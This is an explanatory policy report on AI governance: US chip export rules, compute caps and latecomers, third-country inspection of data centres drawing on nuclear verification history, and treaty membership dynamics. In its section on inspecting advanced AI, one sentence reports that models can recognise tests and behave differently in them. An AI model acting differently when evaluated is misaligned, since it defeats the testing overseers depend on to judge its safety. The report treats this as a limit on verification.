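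American policy then changed in several ways. In January 2026, under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the United States began to review sales of certain chips to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. In March the Commerce Department invited American companies to propose complete AI packages for export, according to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026).

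The current US rules date from 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes two new licence requirements. One covers advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. The other applies worldwide when a seller knows that a data centre will provide companies from China or other embargoed countries with computing power above a threshold roughly equal to 760 H100 chips. BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to stop companies from renting, through third countries, chips they may not buy. The United States also formally removed most of the 2025 rule, including its controls on model weights.

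| Country | Joined the NPT | Chip rule of January 2025, withdrawn | Chip rule of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1975 | Exempt from most licences | Not among the five countries |
| Japan | 1976 | Exempt from most licences | Not among the five countries |
| India | Never | Allocation | Not among the five countries |
| Brazil | 1998 | Allocation | Licence required |

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick determined that the five countries present a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) objects that the United States never explained why it grouped Brazil with four Southeast Asian computing hubs. It suggests that the likely reason is the port of Pecém in north-eastern Brazil, where a data-centre project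 for the Chinese-founded TikTok is located.

Although the rule is not an embargo, Queiroz (2026) warns in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio* that it could affect the Brazilian government's purchase of a supercomputer and private investment in data centres. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Brazil more easily than a Brazilian company can, which would deepen Brazil's dependence on American companies.

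India had signed the San Francisco Declaration four days before the rule took effect, and Brazil had not. Signing alone does not explain India's absence from the list of five, because Singapore also signed and is on the list. Makhana Mornings' *India’s new AI supply-chain declaration reaches beyond the chip* (2026) points out that the declaration does not grant automatic access to controlled technology.

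### How a compute cap would affect leaders and latecomers

A treaty could limit the number of operations that developers use to train a model. Suppose a leading American developer has used 10²⁶ operations and a Brazilian one has used 10²⁴. A treaty that froze both at their present levels would make the hundredfold gap permanent. Under a common cap of 10²⁶, the American developer could not go any higher, while the Brazilian one could still increase its use a hundredfold. A common cap is fairer to latecomers than a freeze because at first it would restrain only the leaders.

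A cap on training would still leave the leaders in AI with large advantages. They would keep their finished models, customers, engineers and the chips to run millions of copies. If a treaty also let them keep models they had already trained above the cap, it would favour early developers, as the NPT's cut-off date does. Exempting military models would also favour the leaders, because the United States and China have the most such models.

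Developers keep finding ways to train models to the same ability with fewer operations, so a compute cap meant to hold ability constant would have to fall. If methods became three times as efficient every year, a cap of 10²⁶ operations would have to fall to about 4 × 10²⁴ after three years. A developer that knew the new methods could still reach the same ability, at much lower cost. One that still used the old methods would be limited to a twenty-seventh of the compute that the original cap allowed. The leading developers treat many of their methods as trade secrets, so a falling cap could hold latecomers back even if everyone obeyed the same limit.

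India might reject any such cap, fair or not, because it wants international rules to cover the use of technology and not the technology itself.

### What latecomers could ask for in return

Sharing computing power would address the shortage most directly. The leading states could pay for data centres in poorer countries, or reserve part of their own capacity for researchers there. One small model is the IAEA's reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, which the agency can sell to a member state whose supplier has cut it off for political reasons. A reserve of computing power could work similarly, but it would cost more to maintain because chips become outdated within a few years.

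Access to models matters particularly to India. After the United States barred foreigners from two Anthropic models in June 2026, Indian officials in Washington raised the danger of an AI "kill switch". S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant in India's electronics ministry, told the South China Morning Post that American officials had assured India that "access to technology, once it is provided, will not be cut off" (Seth (2026), in *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands*).

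That assurance is weaker than the formal agreement India had for Tarapur, which did not survive a change in American law. A treaty could make access more secure by requiring suppliers to give notice before suspending a service and by giving customers somewhere to appeal, though no treaty can fully protect customers from a supplier willing to break it.

Safety assistance would be the easiest help for the leading AI countries to offer. They could share test methods and incident reports, and train foreign officials to evaluate models. This would also benefit the leading countries, since a badly protected model can cause harm far from where it runs. But governments that want AI for economic growth are unlikely to settle for safety assistance alone.

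Latecomers could also ask for a say in setting the cap and judging violations. The IAEA's statute reserves board seats for the members most advanced in nuclear technology, worldwide and in each region. India has therefore had a seat since 1957 without ever joining the NPT. A similar rule for AI would give seats to the United States and China, and to regional leaders such as Brazil.

Review dates are the easiest item on the list to grant, and the NPT shows that they achieve little if nothing happens when a review fails. A treaty that expired unless its members renewed it would give latecomers more leverage. But if the treaty lapsed, the countries with the most chips could resume training fastest, so they might have less reason to fear the deadline.

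### Does sharing spread the danger?

The main objection to these exchanges is that they could spread the capability the treaty is supposed to limit. The standard example is India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a reactor supplied for peaceful purposes. A computing centre built for medical research could similarly be used to train a model for cyberattacks. Sharing efficient training methods would correct the unfairness of a falling cap, but it would also help anyone who wanted to evade the cap.

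One answer is to share the use of a model without handing over its weights. The supplier would run the model on its own servers, refuse dangerous requests and close accounts that abuse it. This reduces the risk, but the supplier could still cut off access, which worries India. Giving an international body a say in suspensions would be a compromise, although the supplier's government would have to accept a delay in what it might consider an emergency.

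Shared computing centres could likewise come with inspections and customer checks. The 2025 American rule offered a version of this bargain, with more chips for operators that accepted security conditions. The 2026 rule shows why the objection to sharing is serious, since American officials believe that Chinese companies obtain computing power through other countries. But they responded by requiring licences and customer checks rather than ending exports, which suggests they think some sharing can be made safe enough.

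Sharing models that are no longer at the frontier adds even less risk. The 2025 rule did not restrict open-weight models, or closed models weaker than the best open ones, because anyone could already download something as good. For the same reason, an offer of older models would be worth little to India or Brazil. A treaty that stopped new open-weight releases would take away something their companies now get free, and the two countries could reasonably ask for compensation for that loss alone.

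### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The NPT could divide states into two classes because a nuclear explosion is a clear event that other countries can usually detect. AI capability grows gradually, and no single event separates states that have advanced AI from those that do not, so any cut-off would depend on a disputed measurement.

Countries would also lose more by giving up advanced AI than by giving up nuclear weapons. Germany and Japan renounced nuclear weapons and still built nuclear power stations, which normally run on uranium far below weapons grade. Useful and dangerous AI are harder to separate, because a model that helps engineers find and repair weaknesses in a bank's software can also find those weaknesses for an attacker. Limits on what AI can do to cause harm may therefore make it less useful too, and countries that are behind in AI will want more in return for accepting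 them than the non-nuclear states received.

India, Germany, Brazil and Japan have less to bargain with than West Germany had, however. The superpowers needed West Germany's promise not to build a bomb because it could have built one within a few years. None of the four countries is close to building a frontier model that the United States or China would make concessions to prevent. They can instead promise not to host data centres for companies evading the limits. The new licence requirement for Brazil suggests that Washington takes this danger seriously. It also shows that the United States can try to prevent such evasion through its own export controls, without giving Brazil anything in return.

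A common compute cap would also distribute the burden of restraint differently from the NPT, which left the arsenals of the five nuclear powers almost untouched and sent inspectors mainly to other countries. The cap would stop the leaders in AI first, and most inspections would take place in American and Chinese data centres. If advanced AI is as dangerous as supporters of a treaty believe, this restraint would make India and Brazil safer even without compensation. That weakens their case for a large payment, but not their case for rules that apply equally to everyone.

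## Third countries as mediators and inspectors

A cap on computing power for AI would require inspections of American and Chinese data centres, and neither government is likely to admit the other's inspectors. A Chinese inspector in Texas could learn how an American company connects its chips and trains its models, and the Chinese government would have the same worry about American inspectors. But neither government will accept a limit it cannot check, because the other might secretly exceed it to get ahead.

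Inspectors from a third country could visit both sides and tell each only whether the other had kept to the limit. Both governments would have to trust the inspectors to detect cheating, report it honestly and keep everything else confidential.

### Tran's theory of brokerage

Tran (2026) argues in *Brokerage in the Black Box* that countries between the United States and China can gain influence from this lack of trust. Even someone with full access to a large model may be unable to tell why it gave a particular answer. Most explanation methods produce a plausible account after the fact, and two methods can contradict each other about the same answer. Regulators therefore rely on audits, certificates and documentation, much as they approve medicines based on clinical trials without fully understanding how the drugs work. Tran concludes that authority shifts to whoever runs these procedures.

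Tran calls the countries that could run them "technological swing states". They have technical and political capacity but cannot impose rules on others, and they stay flexible in their dealings with both great powers. Tran identifies three strategies, each with one example:

- South Korea delays and hedges. It sent more than half of its chip exports to China in 2024 but depends on the United States for security. After Washington restricted chip-making equipment, South Korea obtained waivers for Samsung's and SK Hynix's factories in China.
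- Singapore aligns selectively. It works with different partners on different subjects and has written an AI governance framework that fits with OECD principles and international technical standards.
- India practises "normative intermediation", which means changing how other governments define the problem. As host of the G20 summit in 2023, it moved the discussion of AI from security and precaution towards development and inclusion.

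No third country in these cases verified an American promise on China's behalf or a Chinese promise on the United States' behalf. South Korea was bargaining for its own companies, and by mid-2025 the Trump administration was signalling that it might revoke the waivers. India comes closest to mediating. Tran expected the 2026 AI summit to strengthen India's role as a broker, and India got both the United States and China to endorse the New Delhi Declaration, but the declaration contains nothing that could be inspected.

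Tran chose three capable states that fit the theory and did not compare them with states that tried to mediate and failed. Tran acknowledges that the selection is narrow, leaving out Brazil and neglecting the EU, and that a central position does not lead directly to influence. The theory is therefore better at explaining why rivals might need a broker than at predicting whether they would accept one.

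### The Six-Nation Initiative

In October 1985 the leaders of India, Argentina, Greece, Mexico, Sweden and Tanzania asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing nuclear weapons for twelve months and offered to help arrange third-party verification, the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1985) reported. The Soviet Union had stopped testing that August and invited the United States to do the same.

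The United Nations' *Carta de fecha 14 de agosto de 1986 dirigida al Secretario General* (1986) reproduces the detailed plan that the six published that August. Underground tests shake the ground much as small earthquakes do, and distant instruments can miss the weakest tests. The six therefore proposed to help place five to eight linked seismic stations around each of three test sites, in Nevada, Semipalatinsk and Novaya Zemlya, for a first year. Their observers would also work at 20 to 30 existing stations in each country to make sure that staff used the instruments properly and reported all the data. Inspectors could visit the sites of suspicious tremors and large chemical explosions. Both great powers would receive all the data from the test sites, and each could supply instruments for some of the stations on the other's territory.

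Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, was polite about the idea but thought it unnecessary. In a reply that Troyanovsky forwarded to the UN (*Letter dated 12 November 1985 from the Permanent Representative*, 1985), he wrote that the Soviet Union and the United States could already detect each other's tests. If they agreed on a complete ban, they could also use the methods the six had suggested. He then offered on-site inspection if the United States joined the halt in testing, but the White House rejected that condition, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Offer to Open Test Sites*.

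President Reagan answered with a bilateral offer in March 1986. He invited Soviet scientists to Nevada to examine CORRTEX, a method of estimating the size of an underground explosion from its shock wave (Reagan Library, 1986). The method would help the two countries enforce an existing limit of 150 kilotons while testing continued. In August, he told the Mexican newspaper Excélsior in written answers that a halt to testing was not in America's security interest because nuclear deterrence required tests (Reagan Library, 1986). Asked again about the six in 1988, he replied that American concerns about verification were "of a bilateral nature" (The American Presidency Project, *Mexico-U.S. Relations*).

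Neither government admitted inspectors from the six, but the Soviet Union let the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American group, set up three seismic stations, one of them less than 100 miles from the Semipalatinsk test site (Los Angeles Times, *It's Encouraging*). The group wanted to show that verification was no obstacle to a test ban (NRDC). Gorbachev made the same argument in August 1986 when he extended the Soviet halt to nuclear testing (*Dritte Verlängerung des einseitigen Atomtest-Moratoriums der UdSSR*, 1986). By the summer of 1988, the two governments were preparing to measure one test each on the other's territory (Los Angeles Times, *U.S., Soviets End Test-Verification Talks; Broad Progress Cited*), and they carried out both measurements that year.

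The Soviet Union wanted a halt to testing and gained from any offer that made a halt look easy to verify. The United States wanted to keep testing, so better verification could not have changed its answer. Van der Vink and Paine argue that American opponents of a ban misrepresented the uncertainties of seismic monitoring to protect the testing programme. Some of the American concern was probably sincere, since the Reagan administration believed that several Soviet tests had exceeded the 150-kiloton limit. The two governments checked compliance with that limit themselves once both wanted to.

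An Indian offer to inspect data centres would fail in the same way if Washington or Beijing mainly wanted to keep training larger models. Third countries did later gain a role in monitoring nuclear tests, through the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The treaty is not in force, but its stations already operate and send data to all members. Germany, Japan and Brazil host some of them, while India, which never signed, has none.

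### The Brazilian–Argentine agency

Brazil has more practical experience of inspection between rivals. Under military rule, Brazil and Argentina each enriched uranium in secret. After both returned to civilian government, their presidents, José Sarney and Raúl Alfonsín, met in 1985 and later showed each other formerly secret plants.

Argentina and Brazil began reciprocal nuclear inspections in November 1990 and created a joint agency, ABACC, in July 1991. In December 1991 they signed an agreement with ABACC and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which brought in the IAEA's own inspectors (Nuclear Engineering International). ABACC, based in Rio de Janeiro, designates the inspectors and evaluates their findings, according to NTI, an American group that works on nuclear security. Each country's inspectors visit the other's plants, where they compare the operator's records with their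 own measurements. They use seals and cameras to monitor the plants between visits.

This system can protect industrial secrets. Brazil hid the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant behind panels, which led to a dispute with the IAEA in 2004. The inspectors settled for checking the uranium that enters and leaves the plant and looking at some of the pipes and valves. Inspectors could check a data centre in a similar way. If they know how many chips it contains and how long the chips ran, they can calculate, without seeing the model, the most computing it could have done.

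Gonzalez, de Araujo and colleagues (2024), who work at ABACC, the Brazilian-Argentine nuclear inspection agency, attribute its creation to confidence-building and cooperation on civilian nuclear energy. Both governments also wanted to reassure other countries without accepting the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose terms they considered unequal. Neither had a bomb to give up, and their programmes were similar enough that each could learn about as much about the other's as it revealed about its own.

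Under ABACC, Brazil and Argentina inspect each other and the IAEA is the outside party, so it is not an example of mediation. It suggests that the United States and China could eventually inspect each other too, but they trust each other much less than Brazil and Argentina did in 1990. Brazil could contribute officials with experience of both inspecting sensitive plants and hosting inspectors.

### Inspecting advanced AI

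Some stages of a technology are easier to inspect than others. UNIDIR's *Verification of Disarmament or Limitation of Armaments*, a volume from the early 1990s, recommends looking for "choke-points" in a weapon's life cycle. Research is easy to conceal and often has civilian uses, but every weapon has to be produced. In advanced AI, the best choke points are the chips and the large data centres that house them.

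Finding the data centres is the easiest task. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips for a little over three months and need 40 to 50 megawatts of power. Satellites can photograph such a site's construction, power lines and cooling equipment and measure its waste heat, but these observations do not show whether the computers are training a model or streaming films. A developer could also divide the work among smaller buildings, although this would make training slower and more complicated.

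To track chips, inspectors would give each one an ID when it leaves the factory, record its owner in a register and make surprise visits to count the chips. UNIDIR describes a similar plan to put tamper-resistant tags on weapons, so that finding an untagged weapon would prove a violation. A chip could also help confirm its location by answering a coded signal. If the answer returns within two milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than 300 kilometres from the sender, because no signal travels faster than light. But China makes some of its own AI chips, so the register would miss many of them unless inspectors could also enter Chinese factories.

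Checking a declared training run is harder. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training. Inspectors could start from one copy, repeat a short part of the training with the same data and check whether the result matches the next copy. This would expose a developer that had invented its records, but inspectors would need access to data, methods and model weights. They would probably have to work inside the data centre, on a computer without an outside connection, and take nothing away. They could find an undeclared run only by noticing that some chips or computing time were unaccounted for.

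The last task is testing a finished model. Specialists would try to get it to plan a cyberattack or help with a biological weapon. They would need a version without its usual safeguards, since they would learn little about what the model can do if it refused. A good result would not prove that the model is safe, because models can recognise tests and behave differently in them.

The table lists what each country could contribute.

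| Task | Germany | Japan | India | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding data centres | Military radar satellites | Optical and radar reconnaissance satellites | High-resolution satellites and its own launchers | Lower-resolution satellites, some built with China |
| Tracking chips | Hardware security laboratories; experienced export control office | Hardware security laboratories; close knowledge of chip production | Hardware security laboratories; many chip designers | National measurement institute; small chip industry |
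| Checking training runs | JUPITER, one of Europe's largest supercomputers | National supercomputers for AI research | Government programme with more than 38,000 processors | Smaller research supercomputers |
| Testing models | Research institutes; access through the EU | AI Safety Institute, founded in 2024 | AI Safety Institute, announced in 2025, which links universities | University research groups |

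Testers in these countries lack access to AI models more than they lack equipment. The European Commission can demand access to general-purpose models under the AI Act, so German specialists could take part in its evaluations. Japan's AI safety institute and the EU were founding members of an international network of such institutes in 2024, but India and Brazil were not. Where the EU's powers don't apply, testers in these countries depend largely on what American and Chinese developers agree to show them.

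### Why autonomous weapons are harder to check

An armed drone may show its operator a possible target and wait for the operator to press a button. A software update could make the same drone attack as soon as it recognises a target, without any change to its camera, processor or explosive. An army could install the update after the inspectors had left.

UNIDIR notes that a complete ban is usually easier to verify than a limit on numbers, because finding a single forbidden weapon proves a violation. That advantage largely disappears when a forbidden weapon looks like a permitted one. Inspectors could read a drone's software, but they might then learn how to jam the drone or fool its target recognition, which no army wants a possible enemy to know. They would also have to confirm that the drones in service run the version they had read.

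Armies could instead keep a record of each attack, including who approved it and when. They could immediately send an outside body a digital fingerprint of the record, a short code that does not reveal its contents. If investigators later asked for the record, they could use the fingerprint to check that nobody had altered it. This would help after a suspected unlawful attack, but an army could still falsify the record from the start or keep none for some drones.

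Germany, Japan and India have the military engineers to carry out inspections, but they would also have to let foreigners examine their own drones. India's 2025 proposal did not provide for this.

### Neutrality and technical skill

Chinese officials would have good reason to doubt a German or Japanese inspector's discretion, because both countries are American allies and share intelligence with Washington. Japan also has a dispute with China over Taiwan, so Beijing would probably object more strongly to a Japanese inspector than to a German one.

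India is not a US ally, but its border dispute with China and its membership of Pax Silica make it hardly neutral. To China, Brazil is the most plausible neutral country of the four because it is a fellow BRICS member and has stayed out of Pax Silica. American officials may disagree, since the Commerce Department's November 2026 rule listed Brazil among five countries with a higher risk of chip diversion. All four countries also depend on American chips, which could make China suspicious of the computers their inspectors bring.

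Brazil's lack of technical capacity is easier to fix than Germany's or Japan's lack of neutrality. Repeating a short part of a training run takes far fewer chips than the whole run, and Brazil could train inspectors within a few years if the great powers paid for it and gave the inspectors access. Germany and Japan are very unlikely to leave their alliances to become inspectors.

A mixed team could combine these strengths, though an earlier one had serious problems. In 1954 the Geneva agreements on Indochina set up supervisory commissions with Canada as the Western member, Poland as the communist member, and India as chair. In Vietnam the members often disagreed along Cold War lines. The commission could report violations but had no means of ending them, so it could not stop either side from bringing in weapons.

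The 1986 plan offers a better way to reduce the need for trust, because both great powers would have received the same data and could have supplied some of the instruments. In a data centre, American and Chinese engineers could each build a device to measure computing activity and examine the other's before use. Brazilian or Indian inspectors would then install the devices, guard them and make sure only the agreed results left the building. That work requires less expertise than designing the devices, and a dishonest inspector would have to produce false readings on both.

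## Treaties made without the great powers and how membership spreads

Inspecting American and Chinese data centres would need the consent of both governments, but other states can write a treaty without them. Since 1997, four separate treaties have banned landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons and regulated the arms trade, and neither the United States nor Russia has joined any of them. The effect of such a treaty depends on which states join later and on what the states outside it do.

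### A model of who joins

The economist Scott Barrett has used game theory to study this problem since the early 1990s, mainly for environmental treaties. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) starts from the fact that no third party can enforce an agreement between states, so each member must have its own reasons to stay. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) presents a later version of the model that needs only simple arithmetic.

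In an invented example, ten identical states could each give up a weapon. Each state that does so loses 3.5 but gives every state, itself included, a benefit of 1. A state acting alone has a net loss of 2.5, and three acting together have a net loss of 0.5 each. Four have a net gain of 0.5 each, so four is the smallest group whose members gain by acting together.

The six outsiders get 4 each without contributing. If one of them joined, it would get only 1.5 (five benefits minus the cost), so it stays out. The four members also stay in. If one left, the other three would lose by continuing, so they would stop and everyone would get nothing. The treaty is stable, but the ten states gain only 26 in total, compared with 65 if all took part.

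If the cost of restraint rises to 9.5, no group smaller than ten would gain anything, so all ten countries would join, but their total gain would be only 5. Barrett concludes that voluntary treaties can keep nearly every country fully cooperating only when the total gain from cooperation is small.

Members can change the result by penalizing states that stay out. Suppose each member imposes a penalty of 0.6 on every outsider, perhaps by refusing to sell it certain parts. The table shows what one outsider would get.

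| Existing members | Stays out, no penalties | Stays out, with penalties | Joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.0 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 6.0 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 9.0 | 3.6 | 6.5 |

An outsider still slightly prefers to stay out when there are four members, but prefers to join when there are five, and the advantage of joining grows with each new member. A fifth member can therefore lead the rest to join. That state loses only 0.1 by joining before them, so a small favour from the existing members might persuade it, as might confidence that others will follow.

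The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, banned trade in ozone-destroying chemicals between members and non-members. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, argue that this ban created the same kind of tipping point. It helped that many industrial countries had good reason to phase out the chemicals anyway.

Penalties usually also hurt the states that impose them. If a member loses 0.2 for each penalty it imposes, four founders facing six outsiders each end up with a loss of 0.7, so they would not impose the penalties. The tipping point then rises from five members to six. If imposing penalties does not hurt members but outsiders retaliate with penalties of 0.6, it rises to seven.

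The timing of trade penalties therefore matters. Barrett and Dannenberg ran a laboratory experiment in which players voted on whether to tie trade to contributions to a public good. Groups tried the link more often when a single vote could create it, but it was less likely to work. They did better overall when the link required enough votes to reach the tipping point. A treaty could copy this arrangement by delaying its penalties until enough states had joined. Even then, strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy, as Barrett (2008) warns in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*.

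The model's most serious weakness when applied to weapons is that it treats all states as identical, although a few of them create most of the danger. Suppose restraint by each of two great powers is worth 3.4 to every state, while restraint by each of the other eight states is worth 0.4. If all ten show restraint, the total benefit to each state is still 10. But the eight smaller states can no longer gain by acting without the great powers, because each would give up 3.5 and receive only 3.2.

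Some states give up almost nothing by joining a treaty that restricts a weapon, because they never planned to buy it. Other countries gain little when these states join, so a long list of members is weak evidence that a treaty has made anyone safer.

The model also leaves out stigma. Campaigners hope that a ban will make a weapon shameful, so that even governments outside the treaty hesitate to use it. If this works, stigma is a penalty that is easy to impose, since condemning a government requires much less sacrifice than refusing to trade with it.

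### How the four treaties avoided a veto

The landmine and cluster munition treaties came from conferences that individual governments organised after talks in the CCW disappointed them. In 1996 the CCW's parties tightened their rules on mines but did not ban the weapons. That October Canada hosted a strategy conference with 50 states and 24 observers. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed the conference by inviting governments to return to Ottawa fourteen months later to sign a finished treaty (Global Rift, *The Ottawa Treaty at 29*, 2026).

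Governments that supported a landmine ban negotiated the treaty and adopted it in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States took part and asked for exceptions, including one for mines in Korea. The others refused, and the United States, which could not block the text, withdrew. In December, 122 countries signed the treaty in Ottawa. It needed 40 ratifications to take effect, and did so in March 1999.

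The cluster munition treaty followed the same pattern. Cluster munitions scatter dozens or hundreds of small bombs, some of which fail to explode and later kill civilians. In November 2006, the CCW's parties could not agree to negotiate a ban, so Norway invited willing states to meet in Oslo three months later. They completed the treaty in Dublin in May 2008. It needed 30 ratifications to take effect and reached that number in 2010. The Mines Advisory Group, a charity that clears mines, says the landmine ban inspired the treaty (MAG).

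The Arms Trade Treaty requires governments to assess the risk that arms they export will contribute to serious abuses, and to refuse the sale if that risk is overriding. It does not ban any weapon. States negotiated it differently, by consensus at conferences called by the UN General Assembly. The first conference ended without a treaty in July 2012, after the United States asked for more time. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the text at the second on 28 March 2013.

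After three governments blocked consensus at the conference, Kenya and other supporters took the same text to the General Assembly. The Assembly adopted the treaty on 2 April, only five days after the conference failed, by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. The United States voted yes, while Russia, China and India abstained. The treaty took effect in December 2014, after 50 ratifications.

The supporters of the nuclear ban avoided the need for consensus from the start. In December 2016 the UN General Assembly called a conference under Assembly rules, which allow decisions by vote. The nuclear-armed states and nearly all their allies boycotted it. On 7 July 2017 the conference adopted the treaty by 122 votes to 1, with one abstention. The treaty needed 50 ratifications to take effect, which it did in January 2021.

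All four treaties needed only a set number of ratifications to take effect, and no particular state had to be among them. Outsiders therefore could not block them, whereas the nuclear test ban treaty has not taken effect because some of the states it names have not ratified it.

### Membership of the four treaties

The table shows the years in which India, Brazil, Germany and Japan completed ratification. The last column covers the United States, Russia and China.

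| Treaty | Ratifications required | India | Brazil | Germany | Japan | Great powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines, 1997 | 40 | No | 1999 | 1998 | 1998 | None |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | 30 | No | No | 2009 | 2009 | None |
| Arms trade, 2013 | 50 | No | 2018 | 2014 | 2014 | China, 2020 |
| Nuclear ban, 2017 | 50 | No | Signed 2017; not ratified by late 2025 | No | No | None |

Germany and Japan have each joined three treaties that the United States has not joined, so American absence alone does not keep them out. Both stayed out of the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which would prohibit the threat of nuclear use that their defence partly relies on. Joining would also require Germany to remove the American nuclear bombs stored on its territory.

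Both countries were able to join the cluster munition treaty partly because it lets members fight alongside allies that use the weapons, which mattered to states whose defence plans depend on American forces. The treaty also permits some munitions that carry only a few sensor-guided bombs, each able to detect and attack a single target, which allowed Germany to keep its SMArt 155 artillery shell.

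Japan attended the first Oslo meeting on that treaty in February 2007 but declined, with Poland and Romania, to endorse the goal of concluding it by 2008. It signed in 2008 anyway. Japan's reluctance at the start of a negotiation is therefore poor evidence of what it will do with the finished text.

Brazil helped to launch the nuclear ban and signed the landmine treaty early, but it has not joined the treaty on cluster munitions, which Brazilian companies have made and exported. Its diplomats also objected to negotiating outside the CCW and to the exemption for sophisticated munitions, which favours countries able to build them. Brazil can therefore be much more cautious about a ban that would hurt its own industry. It can also be slow to ratify treaties, and took five years to ratify the Arms Trade Treaty.

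India has joined none of the four. It complained that the arms trade text gave exporting states power over importers without giving importers enough protection. But India has given up an entire category of weapons under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which it joined in the 1990s. It declared a stockpile and had destroyed it by 2009. That treaty gives all members the same duties, and its members include the United States, Russia, China and Pakistan. India's record suggests that it accepts strict bans when its rivals accept them too.

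### What states outside the treaties did

The best evidence that a treaty can affect non-members comes from landmines. More than fifty countries once produced antipersonnel mines. Landmine Monitor (2025), the annual report of the campaign for the ban, lists only 12 that still produce them or have not ruled out doing so. It identifies just four of these, India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea, as probably producing or developing mines now. Treaty members have destroyed more than 55 million mines.

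Supporters go further. Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm* credits the treaty with contributing to an almost worldwide end to the use of these mines, and Global Rift writes that even the main countries outside the treaty largely avoided them for years. The treaty probably deserves only some of the credit. The United States stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in 1992, five years before the treaty, and has hardly used them since the 1991 Gulf War. India and Pakistan mined long stretches of their border during a military crisis in 2001 and 2002, when the treaty was already in force.

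The restraint has since weakened. Russia has used mines extensively in Ukraine since 2022, and Myanmar's army has used them more. In November and December 2024 the United States announced it was sending antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, which seemed to reverse its export policy. Mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, according to MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026). That figure includes people hurt by unexploded shells and bombs, so it reflects the damage of recent wars as much as the strength of the norm against mines.

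The record on cluster munitions is similar. The United States has not used them on a large scale since the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and its last manufacturer stopped making them in 2016, citing falling orders and the political climate. Russia and Ukraine, both non-members, have used them heavily since 2022. In July 2023 the United States began supplying Ukraine from its own stocks. Stigma may have discouraged production and export before 2022, but it did not prevent transfers to an ally that was short of ammunition.

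The effect of the Arms Trade Treaty is harder to isolate. The United States signed in 2013, renounced its signature in 2019 and remains by far the largest arms exporter. It had export controls before the treaty existed. Russia has no comparable record of refusing sales on humanitarian grounds. China joined in 2020 and could present itself as more cooperative than the United States while giving up little, because each member judges the risks of its own exports. A great power may join a treaty late, but it is most likely to do so when the treaty leaves it wide discretion.

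Of these treaties, the nuclear ban has had the least effect outside its membership. No nuclear-armed state has joined, and none has cut its arsenal because of the treaty. Some banks and pension funds have stopped investing in companies that make nuclear weapons, which imposes a small cost on those companies.

Governments also opposed the nuclear ban more openly than the landmine ban in United Nations votes in December 2025. The annual resolution on the landmine treaty passed by 159 votes to 1, with 19 abstentions. Only Russia voted against it, although the landmine norm has many critics in practice. The annual resolution on the nuclear ban passed by 119 votes to 45, with 12 abstentions. By October 2025 the nuclear treaty had 74 members, about three-fifths of the number that had voted to adopt it.

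### The withdrawals from the landmine treaty

Five European states have left the landmine treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their withdrawal in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. All five governments cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Finland plans to acquire a million mines, according to *Finland's plan for one million landmines threatens civilians* (Overton, 2026). Lithuania had already left the cluster munition treaty in March 2025.

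Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a member at war remains bound until the fighting ends, so it announced that it was suspending the treaty. The other members rejected this and reaffirmed that Ukraine is still bound. Human Rights Watch's *Statement on compliance to the mine ban treaty intersessional meeting* (2026) cites public information, including posts by Ukrainian military units, which suggests that people in Ukraine are making antipersonnel mines and its forces are using them.

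These cases count heavily against the claim that such norms last regardless of circumstances. All five states that left border Russia, which never accepted the ban and uses mines freely. Observing the ban therefore put them at a growing disadvantage without bringing any Russian restraint in return. Their allies in NATO and the EU did not punish them for leaving, and the treaty has no penalties for states outside it, including those that withdraw.

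However, the norm has not collapsed. The treaty still has 162 members, including Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga, which joined recently. Norway, which also borders Russia, has stayed. Finland and Poland had joined only in 2012, so they had spent less time than most members adapting their armies to the ban.

The withdrawals suggest that a ban lasts best among states that feel safe enough without the weapon. This hurts the prospects for a treaty on autonomous weapons, because the countries nearest to Russia have some of the strongest reasons to buy autonomous drones.

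They also create a problem for Germany, whose brigade in Lithuania would defend a country that is allowed to lay mines, while German soldiers may neither lay them nor help others do so. German commanders can plan around one restriction, but this would be harder if their soldiers were also forbidden to use the drones that neighbouring units use.

### A treaty on autonomous weapons outside the CCW

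The CCW's experts have until 2028 to write an instrument that may never become binding. States that want a treaty sooner could ask the General Assembly to call a conference, or one of them could invite the others to negotiate, as Canada and Norway did.

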